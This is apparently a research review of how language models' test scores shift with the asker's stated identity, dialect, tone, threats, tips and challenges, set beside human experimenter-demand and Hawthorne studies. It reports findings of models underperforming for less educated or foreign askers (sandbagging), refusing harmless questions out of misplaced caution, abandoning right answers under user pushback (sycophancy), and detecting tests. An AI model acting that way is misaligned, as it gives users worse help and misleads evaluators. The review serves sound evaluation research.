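*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) examined whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use such requests to manufacture or hide a finding. The researchers made opposite requests in the two conditions of each experiment. In one experiment, students chose how much of $20 to give to a food bank. When the researchers matched gifts dollar for dollar, the food bank received $8.62 more on average than without matching. Asking for smaller gifts with matching and larger gifts without it reduced the difference to $6.20. The researchers failed to remove or reverse any of the established effects they tested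 among 236 students, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people from Prolific, another recruitment site.

In a task about taking money sooner or later, opposite requests to participants produced a significant difference between the conditions in both online samples, although earlier research had found none. The requests had only small effects on people's choices, but the online samples were about three times as large as the student sample. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is significant between two groups of 250 but not between two groups of 80. A large sample therefore makes it easier to mistake participants' slight tendency to go along with the researcher for a real effect.

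*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, that bounding works well where doubts remain, and that the likely impact is limited. This seems reasonable for economics experiments, which usually pay people according to their choices and keep those choices anonymous. Vesterlund's *Experimenter Demand Effects* suggests that such precautions partly explain why researchers have found so little evidence of a problem. An examiner who tests a child face to face may have much more influence.

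### The Hawthorne works

Even participants who don't know the hypothesis may behave differently because they know they are being watched. Mummolo and Peterson call this a Hawthorne effect, a term that comes from a factory, and distinguish it from attempts to confirm a hypothesis. Language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

Between 1924 and 1927, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, varied the lighting and recorded the workers' output. According to the textbook story, output rose whenever the lighting changed, even when it got dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. In a second study, begun in 1927, five women assembled telephone relays in a separate room while the company varied their breaks and hours. Their output rose by about 30% over several years. But the company had also begun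 to pay them according to their small group's output, and it replaced two of them with faster workers. Attention was therefore only one of several possible causes of the increase.

The economists Steven Levitt and John List tracked down the lighting data, which had been thought lost for decades, and published an analysis in 2011. They didn't find the famous pattern. The researchers had usually changed the lighting on a Sunday, so the rise in output on Monday looked like a response to the change, but output also rose on Mondays when the lighting had stayed the same. Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect, since output responded more to deliberate changes in artificial light than to natural changes in daylight. Stephen Jones's 1992 reanalysis of the relay study also found little or no evidence of a Hawthorne effect.

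Observation can still change behaviour, even if the original example is poor. In 2014 Jim McCambridge, John Witton and Diana Elbourne reviewed 19 studies, nearly all from health research, and most reported some effect of taking part. But the studies differed so much in what they did to participants that the reviewers rejected the idea of a single Hawthorne effect. A questionnaire about alcohol may make someone think about how much they drink, while a nurse who notices an observer may wash her hands more often. There is little reason to expect these effects to be the same size, and their average wouldn't predict either.

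The term "demand characteristics" has a similar problem. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* (2012) found only seven studies, which defined the term so differently that their results were hard to combine. The review recommended that researchers stop using the term without qualification.

### An examiner in the room

An observer's effect on test performance seems to depend on how hard the task is. In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others makes people more aroused, which strengthens whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right on an easy or well-practised task, so an audience helps, but it is often wrong on a hard task, so an audience makes performance worse. Zajonc and colleagues later found the same pattern in cockroaches, which ran down a straight track faster in front of other cockroaches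 but took longer to get through a maze. Cockroaches presumably don't worry about being judged, so the effect may not require that worry.

Charles Bond and Linda Titus pooled 241 studies of this kind in 1983. The presence of others made people faster at simple tasks, and slower and less accurate at complex ones. It also made them slightly more accurate at simple tasks, but unpublished null results could explain this gain. The effects were small, accounting for 0.3% to 3% of the variance, or a d of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. They depended surprisingly little on evaluation apprehension, which supports Zajonc's idea that the mere presence of others can affect performance.

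If Zajonc is right, an examiner's presence should widen the gap between strong and weak test-takers, because the same question is easy for one and hard for the other. But Clément Belletier and colleagues reported in 2015 that being watched by an experimenter impaired attention in people with higher working memory capacity (the ability to hold and use information in mind). That would narrow the gap, at least on tasks that need this kind of attention. Comparing two examiners won't reveal either distortion if both watch, so a tester also needs scores from people working alone.

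*Measuring executive functions online* (Dumo, White and colleagues, 2025) tested 109 people online, with or without an experimenter present. Each person did a spatial memory task and a problem-solving task in separate sessions a week apart. The experimenter's presence affected performance, but the effect depended on the task, its difficulty and which session came first. With four conditions and two possible orders, each combination had only about 14 people, so the exact pattern may well differ in another sample.

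## Whether language models answer differently depending on who asks

Asker identity is whatever a prompt states or implies about the person asking the question. To study its effect on a language model, researchers write short descriptions of several askers, place each one before the same set of questions, and compare the results with a control condition with no description. The same model can take the test from a professor and then from a student, because each new conversation starts with no memory of the last. Psychologists studying an experimenter's status need separate groups of volunteers, because a volunteer can't forget being told that the experimenter is a professor.

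A control prompt that doesn't describe the asker shows whether a gap between two askers comes from worse answers to one or better answers to the other. Researchers also need to count refusals separately from wrong answers. If accuracy means the share of all questions answered correctly, a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does, even when the model could have answered correctly.

### Education and country of origin

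In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested three models released in 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The user personas included Jimmy, who came from a small town in Texas, had little schooling and liked fishing and fixing old cars; Alexei, who described a similar life in a Russian village in imperfect English; and others with doctorates. The models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

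On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate when the asker was described as less educated or as a non-native speaker than when there was no description. Accuracy dropped most when the asker was described as both. The drops on SciQ were generally smaller, and GPT-4's were not significant.

Ethan Perez and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when they described askers as very educated or very uneducated. They called the worse answers "sandbagging". The term now covers any test performance below a model's capability, whether it results from strategy or trained habit. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that this earlier experiment used only TruthfulQA, tested no publicly available model and reported no baseline.

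To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of descriptions with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model got right.

| Asker | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No description | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
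| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's score hardly changed. Claude's fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by only 4 for the less educated American, so the drop depended on the combination of education and nationality.

Education seems to explain Llama's results much less well. Llama did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. But when the researchers adapted descriptions from real PhD students' web pages, it scored 89% to 91% for educated askers from the US, Iran and China, slightly above its control score. On TruthfulQA, its best score of the five conditions was for the less educated Iranian in the table. Something else in the descriptions, perhaps the hobbies, must have mattered more than the schooling. An experiment with one or two descriptions per type of asker can't reliably separate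 the effect of the type from that of other details, just as a pain study with one male and one female experimenter can't reliably separate the effect of sex from that of other differences between the two people.

### Refusals and role play

Claude refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign askers, compared with 3.61% in the control and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, and Llama refused less educated foreign askers about as often as it refused in the control.

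Poole-Dayan and colleagues score refusals as incorrect, so part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals. They give exact scores for five less educated foreign users. Averaged over both sets of questions, Claude answered about 76% correctly for these five, compared with 87% in the control. If the 10.9% refusal rate applies to them, wrong answers rose from about 9.5% to 13.4%. Refusals would then account for about 7 of the 11 lost percentage points and wrong answers for the other 4. This split is rough because the refusal rate also covers Alexei, whose scores appear only in a graph.

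Many of the refusals look like misplaced caution. When a less educated Russian user asked which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs. In the control condition, it correctly answered that nuclear bombs do. An evaluator testing Claude's physics knowledge would underestimate it by counting this refusal as a wrong answer.

Other replies suggest that Claude mistook the asker's description for its own. Asked about investing, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". When a less educated user asked about eggs, it claimed in a heavy country accent never to have heard the scientific terms. Poole-Dayan and colleagues class them as condescending or mocking, and the replies do read that way. But Claude may also have been playing the asker, in which case a wrong answer could be part of the performance.

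Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, found that whether models mistake the user's identity for their own depends heavily on wording. They gave models a system prompt stating the user's identity and asked questions such as "Who are you?" When the prompt said "I am" followed by the identity, models took the identity as their own in 77% of checks. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" at the start reduced this to zero, and the models usually still identified the user correctly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' system prompt only told the model to pick one of the answer choices, so it did nothing to prevent this confusion.

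### Newer models

Later experiments also find that descriptions of the asker affect accuracy, but the direction varies. Vijjini and colleagues tested models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, using 31 identities for the asker that covered traits such as religion, race, age and disability. On general knowledge, stating any identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy and raised GPT-4o's. Prejudice against particular groups would not easily explain why GPT-4o's accuracy rose for every identity.

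User descriptions seem to affect accuracy differently depending on how relevant they are to the question. *PersonaDual* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) tested models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which reason at length before answering. User descriptions lowered accuracy on factual questions by up to 8%, mostly when the researchers had picked the description at random. Descriptions that fitted the subject lowered accuracy less and sometimes raised it by up to 4%. However, GPT-4o wrote the fitting descriptions after seeing the question, so they may have contained hints about the topic.

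The strongest recent models may be less sensitive to who asks. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared ten demographic personas on 888 combinations of question and prompt type. Frontier models' accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points across the personas, or about seven of the 888 answers. A model with Africa-specific training lost five to six points with every persona. This is indirect evidence about the effect of who asks, because a persona prompt can give the model a role to play instead of describing the user.

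A description of the asker can also change the length of an answer. In the preregistered study *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmless medical questions to each of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The asker was anonymous or claimed to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Stating any of these identities made the answers about 45% longer. The study didn't score these answers for accuracy, but a grader who likes long answers would give higher marks to the answers written for askers who stated an identity.

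A model should sometimes answer differently depending on who asks. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, gave three current open-weight models 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum, asking each question with 16 different user descriptions and once with none. Explicit signs of an eating disorder raised the models' safety scores by 10 to 14 points, which is desirable. The scores also differed by the user's race, gender and especially body size, which is harder to justify. But a language model graded the answers after reading the user's description, so some of these differences may come from the grader.

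### Dialect and imperfect English

Most people don't state their race or occupation when they ask a question, but the way they write may suggest who they are. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in *Dialect vs Demographics* by asking models to complete 2,219 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working in sales. In others, the instruction was written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English, with no description of the user.

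One of the two models, Qwen, never refused. The other, Gemma, failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals on grounds of policy. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The evasions break down as follows:

| Prompt | Evasions by Gemma | Share of 2,219 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that the user is Black | 630 | 28% |
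| States that the user is white or Singaporean | 848 over both | 19% on average |
| African American English, no description | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no description | 95 | 4% |
| Singaporean English, no description | 16 | 1% |

In Haq and Saldías's counts, Gemma evaded slightly more often in African American English than in standard English, which doesn't fit their conclusion that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", meaning a way round a model's safety training. Gemma evaded far more often when the prompt included a description of the user. The increase was largest for the Black user, which is a real disparity, but the white and Singaporean users also got far more evasions than someone who gave no description. A simpler explanation is that Gemma may often have responded as if the user had forgotten to paste something in, because the sentence openings look unfinished and the descriptions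 came with a request for help.

The quality of a model's response also varies with the fluency of a non-native speaker's English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at controlled levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open-weight models. They scored fluency on five dimensions, from spelling to the development of ideas, each on a four-point scale. A language model rated the quality of the responses out of five. In the dimensions they kept in the analysis, one extra point of fluency was associated with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rating about 0.21 points higher.

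Most of this effect probably comes from less clear requests. The effect was larger for the content and mechanics of a prompt than for its vocabulary and grammar, and a prompt with thin content gives the model less information. The models may not have inferred anything about the writer. The study also measured the quality of writing, so it can't show whether a non-native speaker gets worse answers to science exam questions.

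Real conversations contain subtler cues. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took about 8,000 conversations between people and chatbots and added one question to the end of each. In some subject areas, the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 differed by the person's ethnicity or gender on more than half of the questions. However, with thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny shift in the probability of "yes" can be statistically significant. For medical and legal topics, the researchers had also chosen the questions on which each model was least certain. They measured the consistency of answers, not their correctness, and people from different groups may have been talking about different things.

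### Measuring the spread

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on a version of TruthfulQA in which it had to choose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The system prompt stated one of 18 identities, such as a PhD, a Hindu, a teenager or an unemployed person. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities.

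To summarise such differences in one number, Zhang and colleagues use a measure called personalization bias, or PB. It is the average distance of each identity's score from the mean of all the identities:

PB = (|s₁ − m| + |s₂ − m| + … + |sₙ − m|) / n

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n identities and m is their mean. Suppose a model scores 77 for a high-school student, 80 for a teenager, 80 for a nurse and 83 for a professor. The mean is 80, the distances from the mean are 3, 0, 0 and 3, and PB is the average of those distances, 6/4, or 1.5 points.

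Vijjini and colleagues, who introduced the measure, square the distances, average them and take the square root. This gives outliers more weight and produces 2.1 for the same example, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Neither version of PB uses the control condition, in which the model gets no description of the asker. If the model scored 90 in that condition, all four askers would be getting worse answers, but PB would still be 1.5. PB would not capture most of the effect on Gemma, which did worse with any description.

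On TruthfulQA, PB was 0.89 for Llama 3.3, 0.86 for Qwen3 and 1.50 for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Gpt-oss also had by far the largest PB in the study, 4.48 on MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge benchmark. Factual accuracy differed most between levels of education.

PB is never negative, so random variation between runs makes it positive even if a model ignores identity completely. The main text of the paper gives no figure for repeated runs with the same identity, but another result allows a rough check. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that deletes irrelevant identity information from a question before the model answers, which makes the 18 prompts nearly the same. With this method, Llama's PB fell to 0.15. If all of that were noise, the 18 scores would typically span about 0.7 points, so a spread of 3.8 points is probably more than random variation between runs.

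An effect of wording is harder to rule out. When the question began "I was born in 1985", Llama's accuracy changed by 2.1 points compared with its score when given no description. "I am interning at a company" changed it by 0.8 points. These incidental remarks had about as much effect as a typical change in the user's stated religion or race. Rewording the statement of identity to begin "You are talking to" also raised PB from 0.89 to 1.35.

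A fair test would compare the effect of the user's identity with that of sentences containing no relevant information. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for the reasoning that models write out. Facts about the user, such as age or occupation, changed the reasoning of four models more than uninformative sentences did. But the questions had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show a change in accuracy.

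### Does the model still know the answer?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Llama's internal states still distinguished true answers from false ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell whether an answer was true from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe was 86% to 87% accurate for every identity. The standard deviation across identities was 0.33% of the mean, compared with 1.12% for Llama's own answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that identity affects the model's answers but not its knowledge.

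The probe result does make it unlikely that the descriptions erased much information, but it has some weaknesses:

- An equal average can hide differences on individual questions. A probe that is right on one set of questions for a teenager and another set for a PhD could score 86% for both.
- The probe figure is an average over the ten best attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between words. Averaging ten independent readings would shrink random variation by a factor of about 3.2, which is close to the difference between 1.12% and 0.33%. The heads are unlikely to be fully independent, so this may explain only part of the stability.
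- A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) gives an example involving identity itself, which was readable inside a language model even though replacing the whole identity in the prompt barely changed its answers to opinion questions.

A user's details may change a model's internal states even when probe accuracy stays stable. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's activations to estimate whether information about the user is distorting a factual answer.

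The control condition is more useful than the probe for distinguishing capability from measured performance. Describing the user in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. If Claude correctly answers a question about nuclear bombs when the prompt doesn't describe the user, but refuses when the prompt describes a Russian villager, it has the capability and the description led it to refuse.

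Instructions can also recover some of the lost performance. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-oss not to rely on the user's identity, its PB on MMLU-Pro, a measure of how much scores vary with that identity, fell from 4.48 to 0.61. But more even scores aren't necessarily higher, and Vijjini and colleagues found that similar instructions often lowered overall accuracy.

### Users and evaluators

The users described in all these experiments are patients, villagers, salesmen and students who want an answer, and none of them claims to be testing the model. No published experiment appears to have given a model the same ability test while varying whether the person running it belongs to the model's developer, a rival company, a university or a government institute. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close, but it varies whether a prompt looks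 like a test, not who is giving the test.

The results for users are a poor guide to what such an experiment would find. A model has some reason to simplify an explanation or avoid technical terms because of a user's schooling, but it has no reason to answer a chemistry question differently because of an evaluator's employer, unless it infers from the employer how the score will be used.

Most benchmark prompts include no information about the asker, so published scores usually correspond to the control condition in these experiments. A model's score may therefore be accurate for an anonymous asker but too high for someone like Alexei.

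The missing experiment would need several phrasings for each evaluator, because the sentence "I was born in 1985" alone can change a score by two points. Even with those phrasings, it would take few resources to run.

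## Politeness, threats, praise and disagreement in prompts

An evaluator who doesn't reveal their identity can still be polite or rude, offer a tip, make a threat, or tell a model that its answer is wrong. It matters whether the remark comes before or after the answer. A rude sentence before a question contains no information about the answer, so any effect must come from associations the model learned in training. But people mostly ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so the question is weak evidence that the answer the model just gave is wrong, and reconsidering can be reasonable.

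### Fifty questions, ten times each

Rudeness appeared to help in one small experiment. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in five tones. A very polite version might begin with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Average accuracy over ten runs rose steadily from 80.8% for the very polite versions to 84.8% for the very rude ones.

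That gap is two questions out of 50. A different set of 50 questions would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures how much:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 80% accuracy, a 50-question test has a sampling error of about 5.7 points. If each tone had its own 50 questions, the sampling error of the difference in accuracy between two tones would have been √2 times as large, or about 8 points.

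Dobariya and Kumar used the same questions for every tone, so no tone could score lower because it got harder questions. Only questions whose result changes with the tone affect the gap in scores between two tones. The standard error of that gap is roughly √c/n, where c is the number of questions whose result changed and n is the total number of questions. Suppose that, out of 50 questions, rudeness turned three wrong answers into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one. The gap would be 4 percentage points and its standard error √4/50, also 4 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

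Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless reported very small p-values, because they ran their significance tests on the ten runs and not on the 50 questions. The variance of the gap has two parts:

variance = Vq/Q + Vr/(Q × R)

Q is the number of questions and R the number of runs. Vq is how much the effect of tone varies between questions, and Vr is how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt again. More runs reduce only the error from Vr, just as testing more people can't make up for having only two experimenters. If a model gave identical answers every time, a test that counted runs rather than questions would treat even a one-question gap as certain, although the nine extra runs had added no information.

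In a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) gave GPT-4o the 50 questions again. Accuracy no longer rose steadily from polite to rude prompts. The very polite, neutral and very rude versions scored 82.2%, 80.4% and 82.6%. In the first experiment, neutral prompts had scored higher than very polite ones (p = 0.002), but this time the order reversed (p = 0.02). OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but two significant results in opposite directions from the same questions are still a good reason to distrust significance tests that treat each run as a data point.

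### Larger tests of tone

The 2026 paper also tested seven tones, ten times each, on 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. With this many questions, the sampling error at 80% accuracy falls to 1.7 points. GPT-4o scored between 80.8% and 81.3% in six of the tones, including gross flattery and insults, and 79.3% when the prompt threatened to destroy it.

The scores of two smaller models changed much more. GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower with a threatening prompt than with the neutral one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 7 points lower with threats and 10 points lower with flattery, and both drops were significant in a test that counted questions.

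But the losses mostly disappeared when Kumar and Dobariya (2026) changed the procedure in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. They again used 570 MMLU questions, but asked for written step-by-step reasoning and rewrote the opening sentences to be about the same length. The table gives accuracy in both experiments.

| Model | Letter only, neutral | Letter only, threat | With reasoning, neutral | With reasoning, threat |
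| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

The effect of a threat changed direction in three of the four models. The wording of the threats and the form of the answer both changed, so it isn't clear which mattered. Dobariya and Kumar had suggested that hostile prompts divert GPT-5-nano's reasoning into safety checks, an idea they call speculative. It doesn't explain why the later prompt, which threatened permanent termination, didn't reduce performance.

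Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, gave three models 1,446 questions in neutral, very polite and very rude versions, and calculated confidence intervals over questions. The models usually scored about a point lower on the rude versions. Of 54 comparisons across six subjects, four were significant, and about three would be expected by chance. In three of the four, the models did worse with rude prompts. In the fourth, GPT-4o mini scored 2 points lower on philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. It is still plausible that rudeness slightly lowers Llama 4 Scout's scores, because it lost 1.9 points on all the humanities questions combined (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1).

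A prompt's tone can greatly affect a model's accuracy on a single question. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each, beginning either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". Accuracy with one opening was 61 percentage points higher than with the other on one question and 63 points lower on another. Those gaps are far too large to be chance, even among 198 comparisons, but they nearly cancelled out across the benchmark. A few such gaps may well not cancel out in a test of only 50 questions, which could explain the apparent benefit of rudeness in the 2025 experiment.

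### Courtesy in three languages

The best tone may also depend on the language. For Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, five models produced 22,500 responses to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The researchers call their prompt collection PLUM. They scored each response from 0 to 1 on eight automatic measures of text quality and took the average. Averaging again over the five models gives:

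| Tone of prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Blunt challenge | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Contemptuous | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Plain command | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

On average, plain commands scored highest in English, deferential prompts in Hindi and blunt challenges in Spanish. Mehta and colleagues report that polite prompts improve quality by up to 11%, but these averages don't clearly show this, since friendly prompts scored lowest in English and Spanish. The closest result to 11% is for Llama 3 in English, which scored 10.6% higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one.

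The eight measures cover things like grammar, conciseness and readability, but not whether a response is true, so a fluent wrong answer would score well. The readability formula and the grammar checker were also designed for English, which makes the Hindi and Spanish scores doubtful. The experiment is some evidence that tone changes style differently in different languages, but not that a Spanish speaker gets more correct answers by being blunt.

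### Length and cost

Tone seems to affect the length of an answer more than its accuracy. In Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, GPT-4o's average answer ranged from 223 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the rude prompt to 291 with the flattering one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used 1,222 tokens with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one, 80% more, while its accuracy varied by only 3 points across all seven tones. Companies charge for a model's output by the token, so longer answers cost more.

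Some of this difference is unrelated to politeness. The rude prompt included instructions to answer immediately and not "give any extra text", the neutral one included a request for a single letter, and the polite one included a request to evaluate the question carefully. A fair test of rudeness would use the same request for brevity in every tone.

### Emotions, tips and penalties

Expressing an emotion in a prompt has little effect on scores on average. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most scores stayed close to the baseline, and they varied most on questions about social situations. On school mathematics problems, the emotional sentence changed four models' accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by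 1.3 to 7.8 points, although some paraphrases may have garbled the mathematics.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, report that encouragement raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 91% to 93%. But their baseline prompts, which had no added emotion, scored from 89% to 93% in different comparisons, a range larger than the apparent benefit.

The idea of tipping a model came from a social media post, and *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) included an early test with tips of $1 to $1,000. A much broader test, *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from promising payment. It gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. The models got 68.6% right when promised $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no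 payment. In people, a tiny bonus had raised scores on a key-pressing task by 40%.

Belotti and colleagues argue that a model can't hold back effort, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That is too simple for models that reason at length, since they can write more or less before answering. Still, the result suggests that promising money isn't a useful way to get more effort from a model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" had no effect in any of the four agent tasks where the researchers tried them. Incentives that changed a task's scoring rules did affect behaviour.

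A model's self-rated motivation may also rise without any improvement in its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts meant to induce guilt raised the self-rated motivation of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, from 81 to 90. Its performance score was 5.11 with and without those prompts.

Incentives have a clearer effect on whether a model answers at all. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes a labelling task in which some texts didn't reveal a person's occupation, so the right response was "cannot determine". Models gave an unsupported occupation in 17.0% of cases. This rose to 29.3% when the prompt included an offer of money for definite answers, and to 25.7% when it included a threat to remove the labeller for low accuracy. The offer rewarded guessing, so the models were partly following the prompt. The increase under the threat is more troubling because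 that prompt called for accuracy.

Promised praise can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?*, the researchers told an open-weight OpenAI model either that they valued caution or that they valued confident, concise answers. On mathematics problems, the model hedged in 3 or 4 of 24 runs under the first instruction and in 1 of 24 under the second. Accuracy was identical at one reasoning setting and differed by three answers out of 24 at the other, well within chance. A grader who penalises hedging could still mark the two conditions quite differently.

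### Why a model might give way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval can produce it unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

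Suppose raters can check the facts in 80 of 100 comparisons, and pick the correct answer each time. In the other 20, they hold a mistaken belief that they can't check, and pick the answer that agrees with it. A reward model best predicts all 100 choices by rewarding accuracy where raters can check the facts and agreement with their beliefs where they can't. A language model trained on those rewards will learn to defer to the user on hard questions when the user seems to have a view.

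In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged the answers of ten models with lines such as "Are you sure?" and reported that accuracy fell. Researchers have often summarised such experiments with a flip rate, the share of answers that change after a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that a flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore uses two rates: the share of right answers that a model abandons when the user objects without giving new information, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the user supplies relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the first rate while correcting none of its errors.

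### Right answers abandoned, wrong answers repaired

The effect of a challenge on accuracy depends on both rates. If a model starts with accuracy p, abandons a share a of its right answers and repairs a share r of its wrong ones, then:

accuracy after the challenge = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives both rates for two small open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, which faced the same kinds of objection whether their answers were right or wrong. Huang and Zhang give comparable figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic. They replaced its answers to arithmetic problems with worked solutions, some correct and some with a deliberate mistake, then questioned both kinds in two ways. The last column applies the formula to a model that starts at 80%.

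| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Qwen | 41.8% | 12.5% | 49% |
| Small Llama | 43.1% | 14.0% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6, first challenge | 6% | 57% | 87% |
| Sonnet 4.6, second challenge | 4% | 38% | 84% |

Questioning every answer would drastically lower the small models' scores and improve Sonnet's. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and Sonnet was given a worked solution. But Sonnet also did well when challenged about its own answers. Under four of six civil objections, the share of its replies with visible calculation rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and roughly nine in ten of those replies reached the right conclusion. In these cases Sonnet could do better than its first answer showed, and the challenge led it to work the problem out.

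By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, when the user mildly stated the opposite answer. It mostly switched without showing any new working. In one example, it wrote that it would recalculate, then gave a new wrong value without showing any calculation.

Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, so these results exclude answers that would have changed without it. They tested eleven commercial models this way, including GPT-6 Astra, although only six did the arithmetic. Most ran with reasoning switched off, so they might resist objections better, or recalculate more often, in normal use.

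An evaluator who objects only to wrong answers will raise the score even of a sycophantic model. The small Qwen model would go from 80% to 82.5%, because it would correct some of its mistakes and its right answers would never be challenged. On a multiple-choice test, the objection also rules out one of the options. Clever Hans's questioners gave away answers in much the same way when they moved their heads as his taps reached the right number. To avoid this, an evaluator can challenge every answer or a random sample of all the answers.

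### Opinions, doubts and insults

Models that resist one kind of objection may change their verdicts in response to another. Huang and Zhang asked models to judge 240 moral situations, then either stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently or mildly questioned the model's verdict without offering another. The figures are the percentage-point increase in changed verdicts compared with a replay without the objection.

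| Model | User states the opposite view | User expresses mild doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

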